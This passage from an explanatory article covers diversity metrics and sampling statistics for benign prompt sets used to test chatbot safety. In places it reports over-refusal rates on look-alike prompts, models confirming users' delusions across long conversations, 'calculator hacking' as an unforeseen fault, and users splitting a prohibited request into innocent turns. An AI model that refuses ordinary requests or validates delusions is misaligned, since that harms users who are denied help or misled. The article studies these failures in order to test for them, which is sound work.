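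- **Balance.** Five questions about Python and one each about recipes, medicines and tax also make four kinds, but the set is less balanced than one with two of each.
- **Disparity.** Two questions each about Python, Java, JavaScript and SQL make four equally common kinds. All four are computer languages, so the set has less disparity than one about Python, recipes, medicines and tax.

A more diverse prompt set is not always better. Ordinary traffic is unbalanced, so a sample meant to represent it should be unbalanced too, while a sample meant to cover different kinds of prompts evenly should be more balanced than the traffic. Measured diversity also depends on how finely the tester sorts the prompts. For example, prompts about four programming languages could count as four kinds or as one.

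### Measures based on word sequences

The simplest measures compare wording. Distinct-*n* is the number of different sequences of *n* words in a set, divided by the total number of sequences of that length. "How do I kill a Python process" and "How do I kill a garden weed" each contain six pairs of neighbouring words. They share four, so 8 of the 12 pairs are different and distinct-2 is 0.67. If the second prompt were "What ends a running Python script", all 11 pairs would be different and distinct-2 would be 1. The measure therefore gives these two versions of one question a higher score than the two questions on unrelated subjects.

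Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, which scores a machine translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human translation. Self-BLEU scores each prompt against the rest of the set in the same way, then averages the results. If only word pairs are counted, the prompts about the process and the weed would each score 4/6, or 0.67. The usual version combines sequences of one to four words. A lower self-BLEU means less repetition, and so a more diverse set.

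Both measures depend on the size of the set. Common phrases recur more often in a large set, which lowers distinct-*n* and raises self-BLEU. A fair comparison needs random subsets of equal size.

### How FalseReject reports diversity

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used these two measures to compare its collection of look-alike prompts with four earlier ones. The refusal rates are averages over eight models, using up to 1,000 prompts from each set.

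| Set | Prompts | Sensitive topics | Written by | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 18 | People | 0.21 | 0.69 | 12% |
| OKTest | 350 | 18 | People | 0.31 | 0.64 | 20% |
| PHTest | 3,260 | 10 | Models | 0.40 | 0.52 | 14% |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 | 10 | Models | 0.35 | 0.53 | 6% |
| FalseReject | 16,000 | 44 | Models | 0.26 | 0.65 | 41% |

FalseReject has the most varied wording of the three model-written sets, and XSTest has the most varied wording of all. This doesn't mean that XSTest's 250 prompts cover more topics than OR-Bench's 80,000, because neither measure depends on what the prompts are about. XSTest's small size may also have helped its scores.

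The number of topics measures variety only in the kinds of harm that the prompts resemble. FalseReject's 44 topics include malware, animal-related crimes and unqualified medical advice. A set could cover all of them without including ordinary requests, such as those for a packing list or a spreadsheet formula.

The table has no measure of balance or disparity, although the developers worked on both by evening out the topics and using embeddings to remove prompts that were too similar. The refusal rate shows how difficult the prompts are for these models. FalseReject's rate is high partly because its developers kept only prompts that at least one of four models had refused.

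### Measures based on embeddings

Measures based on embeddings can treat two versions of one question as near-repeats. Most of these measures start with the cosine similarity of each pair of prompts, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

**Mean pairwise distance** is the average of the distance *dᵢⱼ* between prompts *i* and *j* over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs in a set of *n* prompts. It is easy to understand, but adding topics changes it little once a set has more than a few. For a large set spread evenly over *k* wholly unlike topics, it is about 1 − 1/*k*, which gives 0.5 for two topics, 0.9 for ten, 0.95 for 20 and 0.98 for 50. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, criticise the measure for this loss of sensitivity.

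**Cluster entropy** is −Σ *f*_c ln *f*_c, where *f*_c is the share of prompts in cluster *c*. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of clusters, which is the number of equally filled clusters that would have the same entropy. The set with five Python questions and three others has an entropy of 1.07 and an effective number of 2.9, although it contains four kinds of prompt.

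Some researchers instead divide the entropy by its maximum, so that a perfectly balanced set scores 1. *CoverSynth* (2026), a method for generating tests of document search, does this with the shares of questions written for different kinds of user. Cluster entropy reflects variety and balance but not disparity, because its formula doesn't include the distances between clusters.

**Graph entropy** is based on how evenly the distances are spread. For each prompt, the program divides the distance to every other prompt by the sum of all these distances. The resulting fractions add up to 1, so the program can calculate their entropy. It then adds up the entropies of all the prompts:

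*pᵢⱼ* = *dᵢⱼ* / Σₖ *dᵢₖ*, and graph entropy = −Σᵢ Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ* ln *pᵢⱼ*

The total is highest, at *n* ln(*n* − 1), when each prompt is equally far from all the others. It is lower when prompts have some very close neighbours and many distant ones. Only relative distances matter, so halving every distance would leave the total unchanged.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi score to give the effective number of different items in a set without sorting them into clusters first. The calculation starts from a table of similarities called the similarity matrix. Here it is for four prompts, of which the first two are identical and the others are wholly unlike them and each other:

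| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The program divides every entry by the number of prompts, *n*, and finds the eigenvalues of the result. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, and that constant is the eigenvalue. In this case:

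- (1, 1, 0, 0) becomes (2, 2, 0, 0) when multiplied by the matrix, so after division by 4 its eigenvalue is 2/4 = 0.5.
- (1, −1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), so its eigenvalue is 0.
- (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) do not change, so each has an eigenvalue of 1/4 = 0.25.

The eigenvalues of such a matrix are never negative and always add up to 1, so the program can treat them as shares and calculate their entropy. The Vendi score is *e* raised to that power:

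Vendi score = exp(−Σ *λᵢ* ln *λᵢ*)

where *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues and a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing. For the four prompts, the entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.25 ln 4 = 1.04, and the score is 2.83. It would be 3 if the three different prompts were equally common and 4 if all four prompts were wholly unlike.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2023) proves that the pattern in this example is general. If prompts of the same kind are identical and prompts of different kinds are completely dissimilar, there is one non-zero eigenvalue for each kind, equal to its share of the set. In that case, the Vendi score equals the effective number of clusters. With real prompts, the score also reflects disparity, because two similar kinds count as fewer than two.

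The toy sets show how the measures differ. In the table, prompts of the same kind count as identical, and different kinds count as having a similarity of 0, except that any two of the four computer languages have a similarity of 0.6.

| Eight prompts | Mean pairwise distance | Effective number of clusters | Graph entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Python, 4 recipes | 0.57 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
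| 5 Python, 1 recipe, 1 medicine, 1 tax | 0.64 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 each of Python, recipes, medicines, tax | 0.86 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 4.0 |
| 2 each of Python, Java, JavaScript, SQL | 0.34 | 4.0 | 14.3 | 2.6 |

All four measures rise with variety and balance, but only mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score are lower for the computer languages than for the four unlike subjects. Graph entropy is the same for both because every distance between the computer languages is smaller by the same factor. In a real prompt set, some kinds would be closer together than others, so graph entropy would usually change.

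### How little a rare topic adds

Suppose 1,000 prompts are spread evenly over ten completely different topics. Ten eigenvalues are 0.1, and the Vendi score is 10. A tester then replaces one prompt with a question from an eleventh topic, such as one about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. Nine eigenvalues stay at 0.1, one falls to 0.099, and the new one is 0.001. The entropy rises from 2.3026 to 2.3082, and the score from 10 to about 10.06.

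Random variation could easily hide a change this small. If the tester drew 1,000 prompts at random from ten equally common topics, the topics would not get exactly 100 each. The imbalance would lower the score by about 0.045 on average, almost as much as the 0.056 that the eleventh topic adds.

Pasarkar and Dieng describe the same weakness and offer a family of scores with an adjustable order, *q*. The formula is (Σ *λᵢ*^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)), and the ordinary Vendi score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. Lower orders give rare kinds more weight. For the set with eleven topics, the scores are:

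| Order *q* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 11 | 10.70 | 10.19 | 10.06 | 10 |

They recommend an order between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. But low orders are also more sensitive to differences between prompts of the same kind. Real prompts are seldom identical, so a low-order score may rise because users phrase the same request in many ways. No order distinguishes a rare but important question from garbled text.

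### The 2026 comparison of 21 measures

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested which of 21 measures track variety, balance and disparity. For each component, they built sequences of five 10,000-item datasets in which only that component increased, then checked whether each measure ranked the five in the right order.

The first test used simulated data rather than text. A program scattered points around centres, each representing one kind, and grouped the centres around super-centres. The researchers raised variety by increasing the number of centres from 10 to 50. To vary balance, they kept 50 centres and varied each centre's share of the points, from an even split to one in which one centre had half the points and the next four together had 30%. To increase disparity, they spread the 50 centres over more super-centres, from 10 to 50.

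The second test had the same structure but used sentences from English Wikipedia, with topics as the kinds and broader domains in place of the super-centres. The researchers embedded the sentences with MiniLM, a small model. They repeated each test five times with different random choices and measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order.

On the simulated data, six measures had an average correlation of at least 0.9 on every component, with little variation between repeats. None met that standard on Wikipedia. These are the results for five of the measures:

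| Measure | Met the standard on simulated data | Average correlation on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Graph entropy | Yes | 0.88 |
| Cluster inertia (squared distances from items to the centres of their clusters) | No | 0.85 |
| Chamfer distance (average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour) | No | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Yes | 0.77 |
| Mean pairwise distance | Yes | About 0.5 |

No measure responded to one component alone, so a tester cannot tell from a rise in any of these scores which component has changed. For variety, the researchers recommend Chamfer distance or minimum spanning tree dispersion, which is the length of the shortest network linking all the items. For balance, they recommend graph entropy, which they also consider the best single choice overall, with the Vendi score second. On 10,000 items, the Vendi score takes about a fortieth of the time that graph entropy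 does.

Disparity was the hardest component to measure. Graph entropy scored 0.80 with MiniLM but only 0.50 with a larger embedding model. Averaged over three models, graph entropy scored 0.61 and minimum spanning tree dispersion scored 0.70. The researchers therefore recommend minimum spanning tree dispersion, but only as the best available option.

Mean pairwise distance is the most widely used of the 21 measures, but the researchers advise against it. Its formula may explain why it did badly. If every embedding has a length of 1, the score equals (1 − |*m*|²) × *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the average embedding and |*m*| is its length. For a given number of prompts, the score therefore depends only on the length of the average embedding. If half the embeddings pointed in one direction and half in the opposite direction, the score would be as high as if they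 pointed evenly in all directions. Going from 40 unlike topics to 50 raises the score only from 0.975 to 0.98, and a few topics that happen to lie close together could easily cancel out that increase.

Graph entropy depends on more of the prompts' arrangement, because the program compares each prompt's near neighbours with its distant ones. As a set gains topics, each prompt has fewer close neighbours and its distances to the other prompts become more even. The program also divides each distance by the sum of that prompt's distances, which removes differences in the overall spread of the embeddings. This may explain why graph entropy led on Wikipedia, but the benchmark tested only the order of the scores.

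The test sets were also large collections of single sentences, whereas a compact benign prompt set may have only a few hundred prompts, some with long conversations attached. One of the researchers read 750 of the Wikipedia sentences and found that about 18% did not support their assigned topic. This noise was similar at every level, so it probably did not favour the more diverse datasets, but it may have lowered the correlations.

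A good ranking does not make the size of a score meaningful. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, a software package for calculating these measures, applied three of them to 1,000 lines of text while adding sources one at a time:

| Sources | Vendi score | Graph entropy | Mean pairwise distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90.1 | 6,898.4 | 0.812 |
| News, scientific abstracts | 137.6 | 6,897.5 | 0.917 |
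| News, abstracts, GitHub | 178.8 | 6,900.9 | 0.941 |
| News, abstracts, GitHub, YouTube | 202.7 | 6,902.2 | 0.952 |

The Vendi score more than doubled, while graph entropy changed by less than 0.1% and fell slightly at the first step. Graph entropy's maximum for 1,000 items is about 6,907, so even the news articles were close to the limit. The maximum rises to about 15,200 for 2,000 items, so testers can use graph entropy to compare sets of different sizes only if they first take equal-sized subsets.

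Researchers also name diversity measures inconsistently. Su, Wegmann and colleagues found that two groups had used different names, "Diversity" and "Radius", for the same measure, and that "Remote-Clique" meant a sum in one paper and an average in another. A developer who publishes a diversity score should therefore give the formula, the number of prompts and the embedding model.

### Why the embedding model matters

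All these scores measure diversity in whatever the embedding model represents. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same subjects. With embeddings of meaning, the Vendi scores were close, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for models. The people's essays were clearly more diverse with embeddings of writing style, scoring 3.3 against the models' 1.57. Scores for meaning cannot be compared with scores for style.

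A benign set written by a language model might cover as many subjects as real users do but phrase every request in tidy, complete sentences. A tester who used only embeddings of meaning would miss this uniformity, which matters because a filter may react to wording. It makes sense to calculate the diversity score twice, once for meaning and once for style.

Even embedding models designed for the same purpose can give different results. In the comparison of 21 measures, mean pairwise distance was weak on both variety and balance with MiniLM, reasonable on both with a second model, and strong on balance but weak on variety with a third. Embedding size matters too, because a Vendi score based on cosine similarity cannot exceed the number of values in each embedding, which is 384 for MiniLM.

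### A high score does not show resemblance to traffic

None of the measures described so far uses information about the chatbot's traffic. A prompt set covering ten cookery topics can have the same Vendi score as one covering ten programming topics, even if nobody asks the chatbot about cookery.

Selecting prompts for diversity can also make a set less representative of ordinary traffic. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose web pages for training language models. A random subset had a Vendi score of 168, and a subset selected for diversity had a score of 204. The random subset represented the original mix of pages, so the higher score reflects a departure from it. Such a departure may be desirable in a sample meant to be evenly spread, but it is a warning sign in a set meant to mirror usage.

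A tester can compare a set's diversity score with the scores of random samples of ordinary traffic of the same size. A much lower score suggests that the set is too narrow or repetitive, and a much higher score suggests that it over-represents unusual prompts. A similar score is consistent with the set being representative but does not prove it.

### Measures that use a reference population

To measure resemblance directly, a tester needs a reference population, such as a large random sample of the chatbot's logs. The tester can then find the distance from each reference message to the nearest prompt in the test set. The average distance shows how well the set covers the traffic overall, and the maximum shows the worst gap. Farthest-point selection is designed to keep that maximum small.

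For example, suppose six prompts lie at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 12 on a line, and the first four are about Python. If a set contains the prompts at 0, 3, 7 and 12, the distance from each of the six prompts to the nearest one in the set averages 0.33, with a maximum of 1. If the set contains the four Python prompts instead, the average is 2.17 and the maximum is 9.

*CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which compares simulated chatbot users with real people, measures distances in both directions. It adds the average distance from each person to the nearest simulated user to the average distance from each simulated user to the nearest person, then adjusts for how much people differ from each other. For a benign prompt set compared with ordinary traffic, the first average would be large if the set lacked a kind of request that people make, and the second would be large if the developers had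 invented prompts that nobody sends.

The tester can learn little about proportions from nearest distances, because one prompt can be close to a thousand similar messages. To check proportions, the tester can cluster the traffic, assign each test prompt to the nearest cluster and compare each cluster's share of the traffic with its share of the test set. Half the sum of the absolute differences summarizes the mismatch. It is 0 if the shares match and 1 if no cluster contains both traffic and test prompts. If the traffic is 90% everyday requests, 9% questions about medicines and 1% computer security, and the test set is split equally among the three, the result is 0.57. To match the traffic, 57% of the test prompts would have to be replaced with prompts from other clusters.

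A tester who has drawn prompts at random within each cluster can correct such a mismatch by weighting the prompts, but weighting cannot correct for a cluster with no prompts. *CoverSynth* reports the share of clusters that receive no test question, although its clusters contain documents rather than users' messages. The same figure for a benign set would show how much of the traffic the tester had not sampled at all.

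The next table compares four sets of 1,000 prompts against traffic that is spread evenly over ten completely dissimilar topics. As before, prompts on the same topic count as identical.

| Test set | Vendi score | Average similarity to traffic | Average distance to nearest prompt | Difference in shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts on each topic | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 910 on one topic, 10 on each of the others | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.81 |
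| 1,000 on one topic | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 on each of ten topics absent from the traffic | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The difference in shares is the only measure that distinguishes all four sets. A perfect sample and a single-topic set have the same average similarity to the traffic, because messages in diverse traffic are seldom similar to one another.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. With neural embeddings, the average similarity was 0.19 within the benchmarks but only 0.055 between the benchmarks and the real messages. The 0.19 figure is good evidence that the benchmarks are narrow. The 0.055 figure is hard to interpret without the average similarity among the real messages, which might also be low.

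Kaur also used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that takes this into account. In its simplest form, it adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. In the toy traffic example, the perfect sample scores 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 and the set with one topic scores 1 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9. This measure and a second measure of the distance between distributions both confirmed that the benchmarks differed from the real messages. That difference is expected for harmful prompts, which are meant to resemble attacks rather than everyday use, but a tester could apply the same method to a benign set.

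Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no upper limit on failures in another, unless the tester can justify an assumption linking the two. If all of a filter's mistakes fell in a cluster missing from the benign set, the measured false-refusal rate would be zero, no matter how many users in that cluster the filter blocked.

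## How rare failures escape a compact set

A developer whose model has passed a test on a compact set may reason that the set covers ordinary use, the model passed, and so the model is safe in ordinary use. Passing here means that no prompt produced a failure, whether a false refusal or a bad reply. The argument has four premises:

1. The set comes from the traffic the model will meet.
2. One prompt can stand for its cluster.
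3. One response shows what a prompt can produce.
4. Failures are common enough to appear in a set of this size.

If any of them is false, a model can pass the test and still fail users every day.

### The set comes from the traffic the model will meet

This premise is false if the prompts come from an earlier period, different users, or filtered logs. It can also become false after release, because people may bring new tasks to a more capable model.

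Imperfectly matched traffic can still predict failure rates tolerably well. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's conversations from 2023 and 2024 predicted the failure rates of much newer OpenAI models to within roughly a factor of three on average, though the errors were far larger for faults connected with agentic tasks. An error of threefold hardly matters to a developer deciding whether a fault affects 1 reply in 100 or 1 in 10,000. But the comparison covered only 19 categories of fault that OpenAI was already tracking, so it provides no evidence about faults that nobody had thought to look for.

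### One prompt can stand for its cluster

One prompt can represent its cluster only if the system treats close neighbours alike, which models did not do on the capability benchmarks that Kjorvezir and colleagues shortened. Some failures do have a cause that a whole cluster shares. If a filter blocks every question about poisons because of the subject, any prompt from that cluster will expose the fault. A tester who draws prompts at random from the traffic can estimate the overall failure rate without assuming that neighbours are treated alike, and needs that assumption only to draw conclusions about a particular cluster.

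Testing a handful of prompts per cluster can miss even frequent failures. If the system answers ten random prompts from a cluster properly, its failure rate there could still be as high as 26%, because a system that bad would pass all ten about one time in twenty. This is a serious problem for sets spread evenly across clusters. Suppose a set has ten prompts from each of 300 clusters, and one cluster accounts for 20% of the traffic. A system that failed on 26% of that cluster and nowhere else would fail on about 5% of all messages, yet have a one in twenty chance of passing the whole test. A random sample of 3,000 messages would almost certainly expose the problem.

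### One response shows what a prompt can produce

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing some unwanted behaviour (its elicitation probability), a tester would need to sample about 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing that behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many harmful requests that the model nearly always refuses still have elicitation probabilities above zero but below 1%.

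Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent one model the same risky prompts 100 times each at several temperatures, a setting that controls how random the replies are. The model failed in about 5.5% of replies at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature one. These averages don't show how many prompts had mixed results, since a model that always failed on 5.5% of the prompts would score the same. Broadwater then compared four models on about 225 other prompts. The models looked similar with three responses per prompt, but their failure rates differed substantially with 20 to 100. The test with more responses also used higher temperatures, which may explain part of the difference.

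Published results can hide this variation. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card counts prompts rather than responses. One of the four prompts had disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

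The best argument for taking one response per prompt is that each user message also gets only one. For estimating the overall failure rate, 3,000 responses to 3,000 different prompts are usually better than ten responses to each of 300. But one good response does not show that the same prompt will always get one, and some prompts are very common. If a button in an app sends the same instruction a million times a day, a 0.1% chance of eliciting a failure means about 1,000 failures a day.

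### Failures are common enough to appear

If a system fails on a share *p* of traffic, the chance that it passes all *n* independent random prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is a 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were higher, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The fourth column of this table uses the same formula for a failure that affects 1 message in 10,000.

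| Prompts, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million messages | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200,000 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 90% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 | Below 0.01% |

A test with no failures in 3,000 prompts is therefore compatible with 100,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, because the bound is only the highest plausible rate.

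The fourth column also gives the chance that a kind of prompt is absent from the set. A subject that makes up 1 in 10,000 messages will be missing from about 90% of random samples of 1,000 messages.

A compact prompt set is best at catching common failures, and Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks undervalue clean results for these. With 299 prompts, a tester has only a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of responses. Keeping that chance at 5% takes about 3,000 prompts for a fault that affects 0.1% of responses, and about 30,000 for one that affects 0.01%. How rare a fault the test needs to catch depends on the harm. An operator could tolerate one badly formatted table in 1,000 replies, but not one reply in 1,000 that encourages a suicidal person to act.

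### Repeated and related prompts

These calculations assume that every prompt is an independent random draw. Prompts written from the same template, messages from one conversation and repeated responses to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an independent draw would. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each related group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same).

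For 3,000 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the set is equivalent to about 1,580 independent prompts and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.19%. With groups of 25, the set is equivalent to about 880 independent prompts and the bound is 0.34%. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate when there are no failures, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

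Related prompts also make it easier to miss a subject altogether. If 1,000 messages come from 100 conversations, and a subject appears in only 1 conversation in 10,000, the set has about a 99% chance of missing it.

### Estimating what the sample has not seen

A tester can estimate what share of traffic belongs to kinds of prompt missing from a sample. The Good–Turing estimate of this share, called the unseen mass, is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample divided by the number of messages in it. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces the method to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953.

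Suppose a random sample of 20 messages contains seven about programming, five about emails, four about recipes, and one each about travel, tax, medicines and a child who has swallowed a cleaning product. Four kinds appear only once, so an estimated 4/20, or 20%, of further messages will belong to kinds that are not in the sample. The estimate uses the kinds seen only once because a slightly different sample would have missed them.

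If 60 kinds of message appear only once among 3,000 messages, the estimate would be 2%, or two million messages a day on a service that receives 100 million. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper that uses the method to study invented facts, quotes a bound on the estimate's error. With 95% confidence, the error is at most about nine percentage points for 3,000 independent messages and half a point for a million. The bound holds for any pattern of traffic, so the error will usually be much smaller.

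The estimate depends on what the tester counts as a kind of message. If the tester sorts messages into a few broad topics, every topic may appear more than once, and the estimate will then be zero. If each different wording counts as its own kind, almost every kind will appear only once, and the estimate will be near 100%.

Related messages distort the estimate too. If the tester took two messages on the same subject from each of the 20 conversations, no subject would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall from 20% to zero even though the traffic hadn't changed. Removing duplicates can raise the estimate. The count should come from a random sample that nobody has yet cleaned or balanced.

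### Rare prompts, rare responses and gradual failures

A failure can be rare because few people send the prompt that causes it, or because a common prompt causes it only occasionally. Suppose a model always mishandles a request that makes up 1 in 100,000 messages, and gives a bad answer 1 time in 10,000 to a request that makes up 10% of traffic. On a service with 100 million messages a day, each fault causes about 1,000 failures daily, and each has a 3% chance of appearing in a test of 3,000 random prompts.

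The two faults need different searches. To find the rare prompt, the tester has to look through more traffic or think of the subject independently, but one response will then reveal the fault. The common request is already in the set about 300 times, but the tester needs roughly 30,000 responses to it for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one.

Other failures build up over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines these as cases in which the whole conversation breaks the policy, although every exchange looks low-risk when judged alone. For example, a user might split a prohibited request into a series of innocent questions. No single exchange would give a tester reason to record a failure, so collecting more single messages would not reveal the problem.

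A model's behaviour can also get worse as a conversation goes on. Suppose a model never fails in its first 20 replies but fails in 2% of later ones, and 1% of all replies come that late. The overall failure rate is 0.02%, and a test on 3,000 random conversation prefixes has a 55% chance of finding no failures. Yet a user whose conversation runs to 50 replies has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one.

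Even a long conversation prefix is an incomplete test, because an older model wrote the earlier replies. The new model might respond well once a conversation has gone bad but be more likely to cause that itself, or the reverse. To find out, the tester would have to let the new model write every reply, with a person or a simulated user on the other side.

### What compact sets tend to leave out

Outliers are the easiest prompts to lose. Clustering can drop them, and a tester who reads through the set may delete the strangest ones as errors.

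Even a random sample can miss small languages. OpenAI's published chart of ChatGPT's languages includes only those with at least a million active users. The company has more than a billion active users across its products, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. A language with 900,000 users, just below the chart's cutoff, would make up less than 0.1% of them, and a random sample of 1,000 users would have at least a 40% chance of including none of its speakers.

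Long conversations are uncommon, and many test sets consist of single messages. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that fewer than 2% of teenage users interact with the chatbot for over three hours without a break. This small group matters because safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safety rules.

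Tool use is hard to include in a prompt set because a tester has to reproduce the files, websites and software the model was using. Prompts that need them are easy to leave out, and the set then misses any failure that begins with a misleading web page or a broken program.

Some messages from people in danger sound harmless or even cheerful. In OpenAI's example, someone who has not slept for two nights enthusiastically tells the chatbot that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. A tester who reads the message quickly might label it benign. A model that helped plan the drive would then score well, and advice to sleep first might be counted as a false refusal.

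Sometimes the warning signs are in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that give the model relevant facts from earlier chats when there is a serious safety concern. A set of separate conversations has no such history, so a request that should prompt caution looks ordinary to both the tester and the model.

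### How common serious conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users and messages show signs of mental distress. The last two columns here apply its message figures to random samples and to a service that handles 100 million messages a day.

| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Chance that 1,000 random messages include none | Messages a day |
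|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 90% | 10,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 61% | 50,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 74% | 30,000 |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs. OpenAI describes all of these figures as initial estimates that could change materially. The base rates are so low that a detector that wrongly flagged just 0.01% of other messages could double the reported share for psychosis or mania.

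In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and other researchers from Anthropic and academia used a language model to rate the user's state and the model's behavior in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when the model confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would have a 47% chance of including no such case.

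The researchers also looked for signs of resulting harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have taken an action that conflicted with their values. These may be underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. The statistical margins are narrow (0.045% to 0.052% for the first figure), but they don't account for errors by the model that rated the conversations.

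Many of the reality-distorting conversations got worse gradually. In one group, Claude repeatedly confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or governments were persecuting them, typically over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. A test that used only the opening message would probably have missed this.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so user ratings are a poor guide to the risk.

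### Leaving the tail to stress tests

A developer can argue that a benign set was never meant to catch rare disasters and that separate stress tests do this better, which is largely right for known dangers. If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, a tester would need about two million random messages to collect 1,000 of them. OpenAI instead uses more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide that it chose for their difficulty. On these, an updated version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor.

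Stress tests do not measure how often users meet a failure. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Even the size of an improvement can differ. This table compares the fall in undesired responses on OpenAI's difficult tests with its estimate of the fall in real traffic:

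| Subject | Undesired responses on the test, before and after | Fall on the test | Estimated fall in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

Dividing the work between benign sets and stress tests also leaves some failures untested. Nobody writes a stress test for a fault they haven't imagined, such as calculator hacking before it was discovered. If the fault is also too rare to appear in the benign set, neither test will detect it.

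Conversations that change from harmless to dangerous can also be missing from both the benign set and the stress test. The benign set's compiler may exclude them because of how they end, while the stress test's designer looks for prompts that are alarming from the start. OpenAI has begun to fill this gap with 2026 tests that include long conversations, and series of separate ones, in which the danger becomes clear only over time. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not yet biology or cybersecurity.

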